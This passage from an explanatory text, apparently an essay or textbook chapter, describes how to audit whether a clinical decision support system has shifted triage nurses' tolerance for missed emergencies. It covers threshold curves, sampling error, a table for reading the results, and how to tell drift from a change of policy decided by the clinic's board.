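| 12% | 24% | 67% |
| 16% | 46% | 85% |
| 20% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% | 97% | 99% |

Without the system, the curve reaches one half at a probability of about 0.17, which matches the board's 5:1 ratio. With the system, it does so at about 0.09, so the nurses are acting as though the ratio were 10:1. They catch more emergencies, but their decisions are worse by the board's standard. For example, among 1,000 patients with a 12% probability of an emergency, keeping everyone at home would miss 120 emergencies, which counts as 600 units of loss at 5:1. Sending everyone would cause 880 unnecessary visits, or 880 units.

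With 60 decisions in each column instead of 600, each threshold would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. This drift would still be detectable, but a change from 5:1 to 6:1 would not, because it lowers the threshold only from 17% to 14%. The true margin would be wider if a few nurses made most of the decisions, since one person's choices tend to be similar.

The comparison with the stated ratio matters because the nurses' unaided decisions aren't always the right standard:

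| Without the system | With the system | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the stated ratio | Matches | The display isn't changing the tolerance |
| Matches | Differs | The display has probably caused drift |
| Differs | Matches | The system is helping staff apply the policy |
| Differs | Differs by the same amount | Staff were not following the stated ratio to begin with |

In the third row, the system has changed the nurses' behavior in the direction the board authorized. In the last row, changing the display won't help, and the board needs to find out whether the staff misunderstood the ratio or disagree with it.

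A matching threshold isn't enough to pass the audit. In Green and Chen's detention task, the threshold stayed almost the same while people became harsher on high-risk defendants and more lenient on low-risk ones. The auditor should therefore also compare the steepness of the curves, and repeat the analysis for different groups of patients. Separating the cases by the system's recommendation can also help. If nurses use a lower threshold when it recommends "send" than when it recommends "stay at home", even at the same perceived probability, they may be avoiding blame.

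### Drift or a change of mind

A move from 5:1 to 10:1 can be justified. The board might learn that missed emergencies do more lasting damage than it had believed, or hear from patients who would gladly accept more unnecessary visits. A decision support system that prompted this kind of reconsideration would be working as intended.

The clearest sign of a considered change is that the person knows about it. They can state the new ratio or recognize it from its consequences, and they can give a reason for it other than the system's advice. Green and Chen's participants fail this test because they didn't seem to realize that they were giving risk more weight. One of the two Colorado teams that changed their decisions is harder to classify. After seeing the score of 16, a caseworker went back to the child's cuts and argued that the team couldn't rule out abuse. That reason came from the case,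 but the team had the same evidence before it saw the score.

The auditor can also check whether the change lasts without the system. If nurses return to 17% when they stop seeing its output, it was probably affecting each decision. If they stay at 9%, they may have changed their minds or become used to the system's advice, and persistence alone doesn't show which.

The best way to settle it is to ask whoever has the authority to decide. The auditor shows the board what happens to 1,000 patients with a 12% probability under each ratio, without saying which one the nurses or the system currently use. At 5:1 they stay at home, and 120 of them have an emergency. At 10:1 they all go to the emergency department, 880 of them unnecessarily. If the board chooses 10:1, and chooses it again on another day with the order of the options reversed, it has changed its policy. It should record the new ratio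 with the date and the reason, and the designer should update the system to match.

If the board still prefers 5:1, the nurses' decisions have drifted. The clinic can then replace the recommendation with a break-even display in borderline cases, or ask nurses to record a choice before they see the output, and repeat the audit. Individual nurses may sincerely prefer 10:1 and have good arguments for it, but they should take those arguments to the board because they don't have the authority to change the patients' risk on individual calls.
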